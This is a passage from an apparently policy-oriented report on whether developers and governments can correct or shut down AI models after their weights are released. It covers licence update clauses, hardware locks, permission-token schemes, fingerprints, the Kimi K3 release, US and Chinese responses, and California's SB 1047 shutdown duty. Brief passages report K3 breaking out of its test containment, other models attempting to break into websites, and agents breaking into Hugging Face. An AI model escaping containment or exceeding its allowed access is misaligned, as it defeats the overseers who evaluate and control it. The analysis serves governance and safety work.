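Some late discoveries are also avoidable. The developers of Stable Diffusion could have searched their training data for abuse images before they used it, as Thiel did more than a year after version 1.5 came out. No search could find certain other faults in advance, such as one that appears only with a tool nobody has built yet. A margin of safety has to allow for these faults, and DeepSeek's committee will have to decide how large to make it without knowing what they are.

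## Licences, expiry and encryption: attempts to keep control of released weights

If developers could correct or disable copies of a model after publishing its weights, they would not have to foresee every fault before release. The licence for Stable Diffusion reserved a right to update the model remotely and told users to run the latest version, but people can ignore a licence. Researchers have also designed weights that work only on approved chips, or only with permission that the developer can withhold. A lock that users could not bypass would remove much of what makes a model open.

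### The update clause in Stable Diffusion's licence

*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, lets people use, change and share the model for free but forbids certain uses, such as exploiting minors or harassing others. In clause 7, the licensor, usually the copyright owner, reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to change its output. The clause ends, "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

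On paper, these licence terms come close to recall, but a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion has no connection through which the licensor could send an update or a shutdown command. The duty to use the latest version needs no such connection and turns an optional fix into a legal obligation, but the user can still choose not to install it.

The duty to update came from BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, explains that the drafters wanted users to make a reasonable effort to switch to a repaired version after a critical failure. But the clause does not mention critical failures, and users objected that it could make them bear the cost of every update, even to a worse model. Yannic Kilcher, who had made GPT-4chan, proposed a licence without the duty. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, dated 24 November 2022,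 keeps only the right to restrict use that breaks the licence. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an update many users disliked, that same month.

Even the original wording might not have obliged anyone to move from version 1.5 to 2.0. The licence defines the model as the weights that accompany it, and the two versions came from different companies, so a user could argue that 2.0 was a different model. The duty is weaker still for derivatives, because anyone who shares a fine-tuned or otherwise altered model must pass on the restrictions on use but may otherwise choose new terms, which need not include the duty to update.

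### Enforcing or ending a licence

It is unclear who could enforce these terms. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagines a stranger harassing him with a company's improved version of a BigScience model. He cannot tell from the licence's text whether he, BigScience or the company could sue the stranger, and he adds that a successful lawsuit might win little more than a promise to stop.

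In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post about a sister licence, the RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion and mentions remote restriction under clause 7 as one option, but does not explain how it would work. It advises licensors to contact the user first, ask the hosting site to remove the model if that fails, and go to court only in exceptional cases. It illustrates this advice with three cases, all invented.

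Some licences let the licensor terminate them after a breach. The holder then loses the legal right to use the model, but the file stays on the disk and runs as before. To stop the use, the licensor has to find the holder, prove that the use continues and obtain a court order that the holder obeys. This might well work against a commercial host, but probably not against someone who runs a copy at home.

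Stable Diffusion's licensor could not easily withdraw permission to use the model, because the copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" and the document has no general termination clause. Someone who breaks the restrictions on use may still be infringing, but anyone who complies can keep using the model even after researchers find a serious fault.

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel doubt that developers can enforce such licences. They cite an allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Mitchell is a little more hopeful. He thinks a credible legal threat can deter people whom a court could find and hold to account. A well-written duty to update might therefore persuade commercial hosts to install a patch.

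### Identity checks before download

A developer can also use gated access, which means checking people's identities before letting them download a model. The developer then has a list of recipients to warn about faults, and can make them promise to install repairs. But if a recipient passes the file on, as happened with LLaMA, the new holder isn't on the list and hasn't agreed to install repairs.

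Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 10,000 recipients, it is less than 0.01%. Gated access can therefore protect a trial among a few trusted testers, but it is unlikely to contain a model that thousands of people want.

### Weights tied to a chip

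A leaked file would do less harm if it worked only on approved machines. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested two kinds of lock. For a soft lock, they fine-tuned a model to run slowly or inaccurately on chips that lack a certain feature. One small image classifier was 93% accurate in the form meant for authorised chips and about 10% accurate in another form, no better than guessing among ten categories.

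For a hard lock, they scrambled the weights with a key derived from the chip itself. The key can come from the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do a long series of additions, or from tiny irregularities in its memory. Only a matching chip can reproduce the key and unscramble the weights. This worked on a small classifier, and most of their tests used models far smaller than today's large language models. They state that none of their locks is secure on its own against a knowledgeable attacker who has the right access and puts in enough effort.

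These locks are meant to stop a thief who has the file but not the authorised hardware. Clifford and colleagues do not try to stop people who have both, and after a public release that would include anyone who bought an approved chip. A hardware lock can limit how far a model spreads, but the developer plays no part in unlocking the model, so it could not stop working copies from running after it found a fault.

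### Weights that need permission

To be able to recall a locked model, the developer would have to keep control of the lock after release. Handing over a key once is not enough. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a scheme in which the key is a small set of the model's own weights, chosen because the model is useless without them. A user who receives the key can restore the original model in full and then has a normal working copy.

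*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring the owner's permission for every use of a model. The user's computer converts each input into a short code and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it returns a token that is valid only for that input, and the user runs the model locally with the input and the token. Without a valid token, the model gives degraded answers. An owner could recall the model by refusing to issue more tokens, which would disable every copy.

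A hospital could use such a model without sending patients' data to anyone. But if the code hides the input from the owner, the owner cannot tell whether a particular request is harmful, although it can still cut off the customer.

The scheme fails if users can run the model without the permission check. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to prevent this:

| Method | How it protects the check | Effect on speed | Main limit |
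|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | It disguises the program so that the check is hard to find and remove. | Almost none | It has no provable security. |
| Trusted execution environment | A sealed part of the chip checks the token and only then decrypts the weights. | Moderate slowdown | Everyone has to trust the chip's maker. |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | The computer works on encrypted data, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | It is impractical for a full-size language model. |

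With homomorphic encryption, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take from nearly three hours to more than eleven days. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, but Casper and colleagues say that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions.

Trusted execution environments look more promising. Clifford and colleagues list them as a feature of Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics chips, so Cheng and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they write that large models cannot use them yet because no suitable chips are on sale. But a working system needs more than a suitable chip, and a flaw in one manufacturer's design could expose every model that relied on it.

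Every permission scheme also has a mathematical limit. Each authorised answer reveals something about the model, so a person who collected enough of them could train a close imitation that needs no permission. Cheng and colleagues show that the owner must keep the number of answers, N, below

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε².

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the imitator will tolerate, δ is the chance that the imitation misses that target, and c is a constant. An imitator who will accept a rougher copy needs fewer answers, so the owner has to set the limit lower. Reliable values of c and d would be hard to find for a large language model, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a guide to setting the limit. Such a limit is awkward for a popular model, because its users expect millions of answers and could pool them.

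*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that recent schemes for protected release offered only informal guarantees, and that one prominent scheme failed to meet its own security goals. Cheng's team expects a full version of its proposal to take years of research.

In split deployment, a simpler arrangement, users run part of a model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer can disable every copy by withdrawing its part. But Casper and colleagues note that constant communication between the two parts slows the model, and that nobody knows how much the developer must hold back to prevent others from reconstructing it.

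### Models that stop working after a date

With an expiry date, a developer could end the use of old copies without contacting anyone. Research on models that expire seems to be scarce. The closest work may be *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices* (2021), which describes a system that sets some of a model's weights to zero for customers on a free plan, reducing accuracy from 98% to 70% in the paper's example. A developer could perhaps do the same to a copy whose licence had expired, though the system restricts copies according to what customers pay, not the date.

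Weights contain no clock, so the software or hardware that runs them would have to check the date. The owner of an ordinary computer controls both, so an expiring model needs the same protection as one that requires permission to run.

Expiry also takes time to disable faulty copies. Suppose each key lasts 90 days and the developer is equally likely to find a fault on any day of that period. If it then stops issuing new keys, faulty copies will run for another 45 days on average. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update was in general use for only about four days. Four-day keys would keep the delay similarly short, but every user would then depend on the developer for a new key about twice a week. If the developer went bankrupt, a hospital could lose the use of a model that worked properly.

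### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer that cannot control copies of its model may still be able to identify them. A model watermark is a distinctive property that a developer builds into a model, such as a pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a secret question. Casper and colleagues write that a watermark can identify even a single copy. A developer that approves who can download its model could therefore mark each recipient's copy differently and trace a leaked copy to its recipient, which might make recipients more careful.

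Cheng's team built OML 1.0 as a first step towards its larger proposal. The developer trains secret questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. Hosts sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public AI services. If a service gives the secret answer but has no record of permission for that use, the host loses its deposit.

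If a host fails to report a share α of its requests, and inspectors ask n independent questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

Inspectors who asked 50 questions would have about a 99.5% chance of catching a host that hid 10% of its requests, but only about a 39% chance if it hid 1%. In tests on a model with about 7 billion weights, Cheng and colleagues could add around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. The system can discipline hosts that have signed up and answer public requests, but inspectors cannot question a model on a private laptop.

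Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other, even if nobody has marked them. Casper and colleagues report that such methods have reconstructed family trees from weights alone. Hubs could use these methods to recognise altered copies of a withdrawn model, which ordinary hashes miss. If IBM found a fault in Granite 3.1, it could also use them to look for undocumented descendants and warn their makers, who would still have to do the repairs.

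Watermarks in a model's output have a different purpose, which is to help people recognise AI-generated text and pictures. Tse and colleagues warn that people with the weights can remove the watermarks too.

### The refusal dilemma

A developer can recall a copy of a model only if its holder cannot refuse an update or a shutdown. But then someone other than the holder still controls the model, and it is not open-weight in the full sense. Özcan and colleagues use "open-weight" for models that people can download and freely modify. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an open source licence goes further and lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose.

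A model that needs permission to run meets neither standard. Anyone may download the file, but the token issuer decides whether it works. As long as the lock holds, the issuer alone controls every working copy, however many machines hold the file. Casper and colleagues likewise do not count split, hardware-locked or homomorphically encrypted models as open-weight in the traditional sense.

In practice, people who hold locked weights may be able to refuse a repair, but only with difficulty. If the lock led nine holders in ten to accept the repair, it would protect many people from an accidental fault. Like tamper-resistant training, it would do much less against deliberate misuse, because one person could share an unlocked copy.

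*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility of models that people can run on their own machines but cannot practically modify. It concedes that keeping the weights private is the only widely deployed way to prevent unauthorised changes while still letting the developer make its own.

Protected distribution could still suit a hospital or bank that wants a model on its own premises and would accept the developer's right to withdraw it. Cheng and colleagues consider trusted execution environments ready for use with small models on ordinary processors. But such protection would have prevented Perplexity from retraining R1. A government could also order the developer to stop issuing tokens, much as the US government got Fable 5 switched off. A business that chose GLM-5.2 to avoid that risk would have no reason to accept protected distribution.

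Protected distribution could therefore more plausibly replace hosted models than open-weight ones. Anyone who doesn't want a protected model can download R1 or GLM-5.2 instead, and no developer can add protection to the copies of those models that people already have.

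## Kimi K3: what governments could still do after the weights were public

Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, senior US officials accused the company of using banned chips and copying an American model, and threatened it with sanctions. After 27 July, no government could recall the weights. But K3 is so large that most people can run it only on someone else's machines, and governments can give orders to the companies that own those machines. By the end of November 2026, US officials had discussed several ways to do this but had adopted none against K3.

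### Eleven days as a hosted model

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights and concedes that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap was small on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks. K3 scored 57.1, Sol 58.9 and Fable 5 59.9, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

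At first only Moonshot had K3's weights, but it had announced that it would publish them on 27 July, so governments knew when its sole control would end.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot on the social network X of getting access in Thailand to Nvidia GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that he also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, recounts. (The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology.)

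Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily check the accusation about them. Two specialists doubted that distillation mattered as much as officials implied. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI stands to benefit from complaints about copying. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and expects it to matter less as training methods change.

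The dates partly support the doubters. Fable 5 was available to the public for only three days in June, and then again from 1 July, fifteen days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but could hardly have built most of the model from them.

Both accusations are about how Moonshot made K3. If true, they might justify a penalty, but neither is about a fault in the model's behavior that Moonshot could repair. Moonshot released the weights on the day it had promised.

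### The machines K3 needs

The package on Hugging Face is 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. Running the model is much harder. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so a machine needs nearly the whole package in the fast memory of its AI chips to answer at a useful speed.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. Both are among the most powerful chips on sale. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 worked on Nvidia's older H200 chips but needed sixteen of them in two linked servers. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,128 gigabytes, too little for the model, and sixteen have 2,256.

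That arrangement produced about 17 tokens a second for one person and 147 a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests. This might be enough for a small company's own staff, but a business selling access would want more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient service, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

A commenter on Hugging Face guessed that the hardware costs about $1 million, which is plausible. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies about $25,000 for each H100, an older chip than the H200. At that price, sixteen chips would cost $400,000, not including the servers and the network between them.

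Users can't shrink K3 much further either. Its 1.56 terabytes work out to about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already done most of the compression people normally do to fit a model on cheaper machines. Even at one bit per weight, K3 would take up 350 gigabytes, and its answers would probably be much worse.

Most people who use K3 therefore probably do so through a host. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This is consistent with most use being hosted but cannot prove it, because OpenRouter sends requests to hosts and its figures leave out anyone who runs a model privately. Some private copies are also within a government's reach. The scripts of the user with sixteen chips contain settings specific to Amazon's cloud,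 so that copy seems to have run on rented American servers.

### Moonshot's hold on hosts

The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, lets anyone copy, change, share and sell the model. But a company that sells direct access to language models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. This limit counts all their revenue, not just revenue from K3.

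In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Xu and Webster call the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to ask these companies for a share of their revenue. In its earlier licences, Moonshot asked large businesses only to display the model's name.

Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to install repairs, or to stop serving a version with a serious fault. All the customers of those hosts would then get the repair at once, as they would with a hosted model. But the public licence doesn't require updates and has no termination clause, so Moonshot would have to put such terms into the separate agreements.

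The licence gives Moonshot no such control over private users. A company may run K3 internally without an agreement, whatever its revenue. It may also build K3 into a consumer product, because the rule covers only services that give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own coding model on the earlier Kimi K2.5, and it would probably need no agreement to do the same with K3. If the product earned over $20 million a month, the licence would require Anysphere to display the name "Kimi K3", so users would at least know which model's faults to look out for.

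### The British test

K3 soon broke out of the environment meant to contain it during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Both hosts and private users would want to deal with this fault. Ding and Anderson report that K3, unlike some American models that summer, did not try to break into other companies' websites. Researchers said the test showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

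A breakout can show a weakness in the test environment as well as in the model, and this one does not make K3 more dangerous than its hosted rivals. A host can respond to the breakout by isolating K3 more strictly from other systems and monitoring what it does for every customer, but people running their own copies have to take those precautions themselves.

### Measures discussed in Washington

The main measures American officials considered after the release differ a good deal in which copies of K3 they could reach, and none was designed to repair the model.

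| Measure | What it could reach | What it would leave running | Would it repair K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Moonshot's purchases of American technology | Every existing copy | No |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | US hosts that need an agreement with Moonshot | Private copies, hosts abroad and perhaps small US hosts | No, and they might cut hosts off from Moonshot's help |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that serve K3 in the United States | Private copies and hosts abroad | Only if hosts could avoid liability by fixing faults |
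| Compulsory disclosure | Information about which companies use Chinese models | Every existing copy | No, but it would show whom to warn |

The Entity List does little about existing copies of a model. Z.ai is on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), yet Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware in July, and by October American cloud services were offering Z.ai's models. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to train its next model, which may be reason enough to do it, but existing copies of K3 would keep running.

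K3's licence could make sanctions more effective. Xu and Webster cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks courts might treat downloading a model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not block. But a contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the government could forbid by sanctioning Moonshot or by applying a little-used Commerce Department rule against risky technology deals with "foreign adversary" companies. The licence would then require large American hosts to make an agreement that the law forbade. Hosts with less than $20 million in revenue need no agreement, so the ban might not affect them.

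Sanctions could also hinder repairs. If Moonshot found a fault and could no longer deal with American hosts, those that still had the model might have to rely on whatever the company published for everyone.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the administration also considered an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order would apply whether or not a host had a contract with Moonshot. If hosts were liable just for offering K3, most would drop it. If they were liable only for harm from faults they knew about and had failed to fix, they would have a strong reason to install repairs. The second rule would be much more useful for safety, and it would make just as much sense for American models.

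In November, Treasury and White House officials discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the purpose as discouraging use without new restrictions. Disclosure could also help with safety warnings, because someone has to find the users of a faulty model before warning them. The House committee points out that users can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without revealing its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than a piece of equipment. A confidential register might work better for warnings than a public list meant to embarrass companies, since companies would have less reason to hide what they run.

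### Could a ban reach enough copies?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the government should be able to ban a model that fails a safety assessment, whether or not its weights are public. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". He replies that bad actors still need a hub to get the weights from or a cloud service to run them on, and that American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it.

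MacCarthy's reply works better for K3 than for most open models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a home computer, so its users hardly noticed when Runway deleted the official page. Someone who got K3 from an unofficial source would still need access to at least eight of the most powerful chips on the market. If the large American clouds refused to run it, many people would have nowhere else to run it.

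But they could still use hosts outside the United States. A day after the release, Feng reported that Alibaba's cloud division had K3 working with its own chips and that a computing platform using Huawei chips had also adapted to it. Those hosts don't need American servers or Nvidia chips. An attacker in another country could use one of them, or copy the weights to machines there. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad, and wants the United States and China to cooperate against dangerous models. Without China's help, a ban would mostly affect people who obey American law.

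K3's size may also offer less protection over time, because chips get cheaper and developers can train smaller models on a large model's answers, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. A small model trained on K3's answers would be less capable, but it might keep some dangerous skills and run on a desktop computer.

A ban could also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours while the company's sensitive data stayed on its own machines. A government that banned such models would have to give security teams another way to do this work.

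It may also lack the power to ban downloads. Sharma doubts that such a ban would be lawful, and notes that Congress has only passed restrictions on the government's own purchases and systems. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still help after a release, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, the most promising chokepoint is big data centres.

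### What the US had adopted by the end of November

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October, three months after the threats, that the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. On 18 November, Reuters reported that US officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

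A few days later the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, including a subsidiary of Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names all seven, and Moonshot is not among them. The department cited a risk of chip smuggling and did not mention open weights. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary an error and said the company had never diverted chips.

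New chip controls took effect on 19 November. They require a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. If Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand, these controls could make it harder to do so again, but they don't affect K3, whose weights are already public.

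The US government has acted most directly against copies in its own offices. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party services built on its models, and to stop buying them. It signed the order on 24 July and published it on 19 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026). An earlier law already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems.

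Neither measure covers private companies, and derivatives will cause trouble even inside the government. An agency can delete a file called DeepSeek, but a supplier may have built its product on a renamed derivative without knowing where it came from. Removal is slow even when the technology is easy to see. Sharma writes that six years after Congress first paid for rural phone companies to remove Chinese network equipment, the work is unfinished and its approved cost has grown from $1.9 billion to nearly $5 billion. Replacing a model doesn't require removing hardware, but the House committee expects it could still take months.

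### China's draft export limits

China has more power over Moonshot than the United States does. On 16 October its Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would cover the weights of models trained on "important data" if the models had at least 2 trillion weights or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Important data is a broad category of information that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold for computing power and treats important data as a separate ground for control, so the two accounts differ on how many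 models the draft would cover.

K3 is large enough to meet the size threshold, but the ministry said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry presented this exemption as support for open source. It is also realistic, because a Chinese export licence cannot affect copies already stored in other countries.

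The controls could therefore apply to Moonshot's next large model but not to K3. They might not stop that model's release, because the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented for a draft of this kind. Registration could give officials notice of a planned release while they still had time to object.

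According to Shivam, foreigners could still use some AI services through websites, apps and APIs without restriction. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid much of the burden of the licensing rules by keeping its weights in China and selling access to the model. If many did so, the rules would increase the number of models that their developers and the Chinese government could still correct or shut off.

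Some developers became more cautious that autumn. Alibaba announced its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the government's proposal. Moonshot's change came too late for K3, because a hacker who has the July weights has no reason to switch to a successor that is worse at hacking.

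### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual estimate puts open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones. According to Uren, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, depending on the ability measured. AISI compared Chinese models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. Uren considered K3 a significant advance on the April models, so the estimate may have been out of date almost as soon as it was published.

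K3's narrow gap on the Artificial Analysis index suggests the same, but the index doesn't measure the gap in months. A model can also do better on public benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, and developers on both sides have released newer models since July.

The House committee argues that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. Its main example is an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open model could write complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That five-month lag is within AISI's range, so the example does not show that the gap had closed. It is still alarming, because Anthropic can restrict who uses Mythos Preview, while anyone can download Z.ai's model and, by the committee's estimate, remove its safeguards for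 a few thousand dollars.

The lag limits how much time a government can gain by restricting a hosted model. If only American companies have a dangerous ability and officials keep it from the public, it may be four to seven months before someone publishes the weights of a model that can do much the same. Software companies can use that time to find and fix the weaknesses that such a model could be used to attack.

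## SB 1047 and the EU AI Act: shutdown and recall duties for weights nobody controls

Lawmakers can require developers to be able to stop their models after release. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Its final text exempted copies outside the developer's control. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer recall a model. The Act has no such exemption, and no rule for developers asked to recall copies they cannot reach.

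### "Full shutdown" in the first version

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It applied only to very large models, defined in the final version as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the amount used to train any existing model.

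The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers, before they started training a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. This meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", defined as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Taken literally, the duty covered a copy on anybody's laptop, so no developer of an open-weight model could have met it. A court could also order the deletion of the model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

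The shutdown duty ended if the developer could certify that the model had no hazardous capability and would not gain one through later modification. A developer who certified this could have published the weights without keeping any way to shut the model down. The duty remained for models that might be dangerous, where the ability to shut them down would be most useful.

### How the final version treated released copies

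In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May 2024, Wiener wrote that the duty applied while the developer possessed the model and "not after it is open sourced", and he maintained that he had always meant this. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "a person" in the first version, but later drafts moved towards it.

By early June, SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only machines held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models obtained under a standard licence that was not individually negotiated. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The Assembly committee replaced this wording with a simpler list of what a full shutdown would stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The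 committee assured the open-source community that the models its members downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

In a letter of 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that only the derivatives in this list had to be under a developer's control, and concluded that a developer would have to be able to shut down a covered model anywhere. But the bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the duty already excluded a copy on a stranger's computer. The drafting was still careless, and the final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), extended the condition of control to covered models as well.

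The duty could still have applied to someone who altered a downloaded model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and needed a way to shut it down. That makes sense, since this person, unlike the original developer, controls the new model. But hardly anyone spends that much on fine-tuning, and people who ran the original or altered it cheaply would have had no shutdown duty.

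### Would the duty have ended open release?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. In May 2024, a trade coalition that included SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that developers would have to build shutdown into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" near the frontier and warned that safety researchers would lose models they needed to study. Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that his company was worried about open-source innovation. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents' main fear was that companies like Meta would close their models,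 leaving startups with nothing to build on.

Andreessen Horowitz added that attackers could use a kill switch too, much as they can use a back door in encryption. This is a good argument against putting a switch in a file that millions of people download, but a weak one against requiring a company to be able to turn off its own servers, which is all the final version of the bill required.

Wiener replied that the provision was "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers", since publishing the weights ended the duty. He was right, but this meant that a developer could have escaped the duty to keep its model stoppable by publishing the weights, which makes the model impossible to stop.

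The bill also barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer's tests had to account for what other people might do to the model after release. If a developer broke this rule and the model caused harm or posed an imminent threat as a result, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

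The opponents' fear was therefore more justified for the release rule than for the shutdown duty. A company that wanted to publish a dangerous model's weights was more likely to fail the legal standard than a company that hosted an equally dangerous model, because only the host could point to its filters and monitoring to show that the risk was reasonable.

This seems fair, because publishing the weights is riskier. The bill also limited developers' liability. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could have made an equally dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help. A company might still have kept a fairly safe model closed rather than argue with the attorney general about what was reasonable. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging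 Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm open source.

### Cloud companies, the veto and SB 53

The final version of SB 1047 also gave cloud companies a shutdown duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to cut off the machines that customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped a downloaded copy running on those machines without the developer's help.

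The rule would have covered few copies, though. It was aimed at companies training huge models, and most people who rent machines to run a finished model use far less computing power. For example, the Kimi K3 user's sixteen H200 chips each perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would need about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

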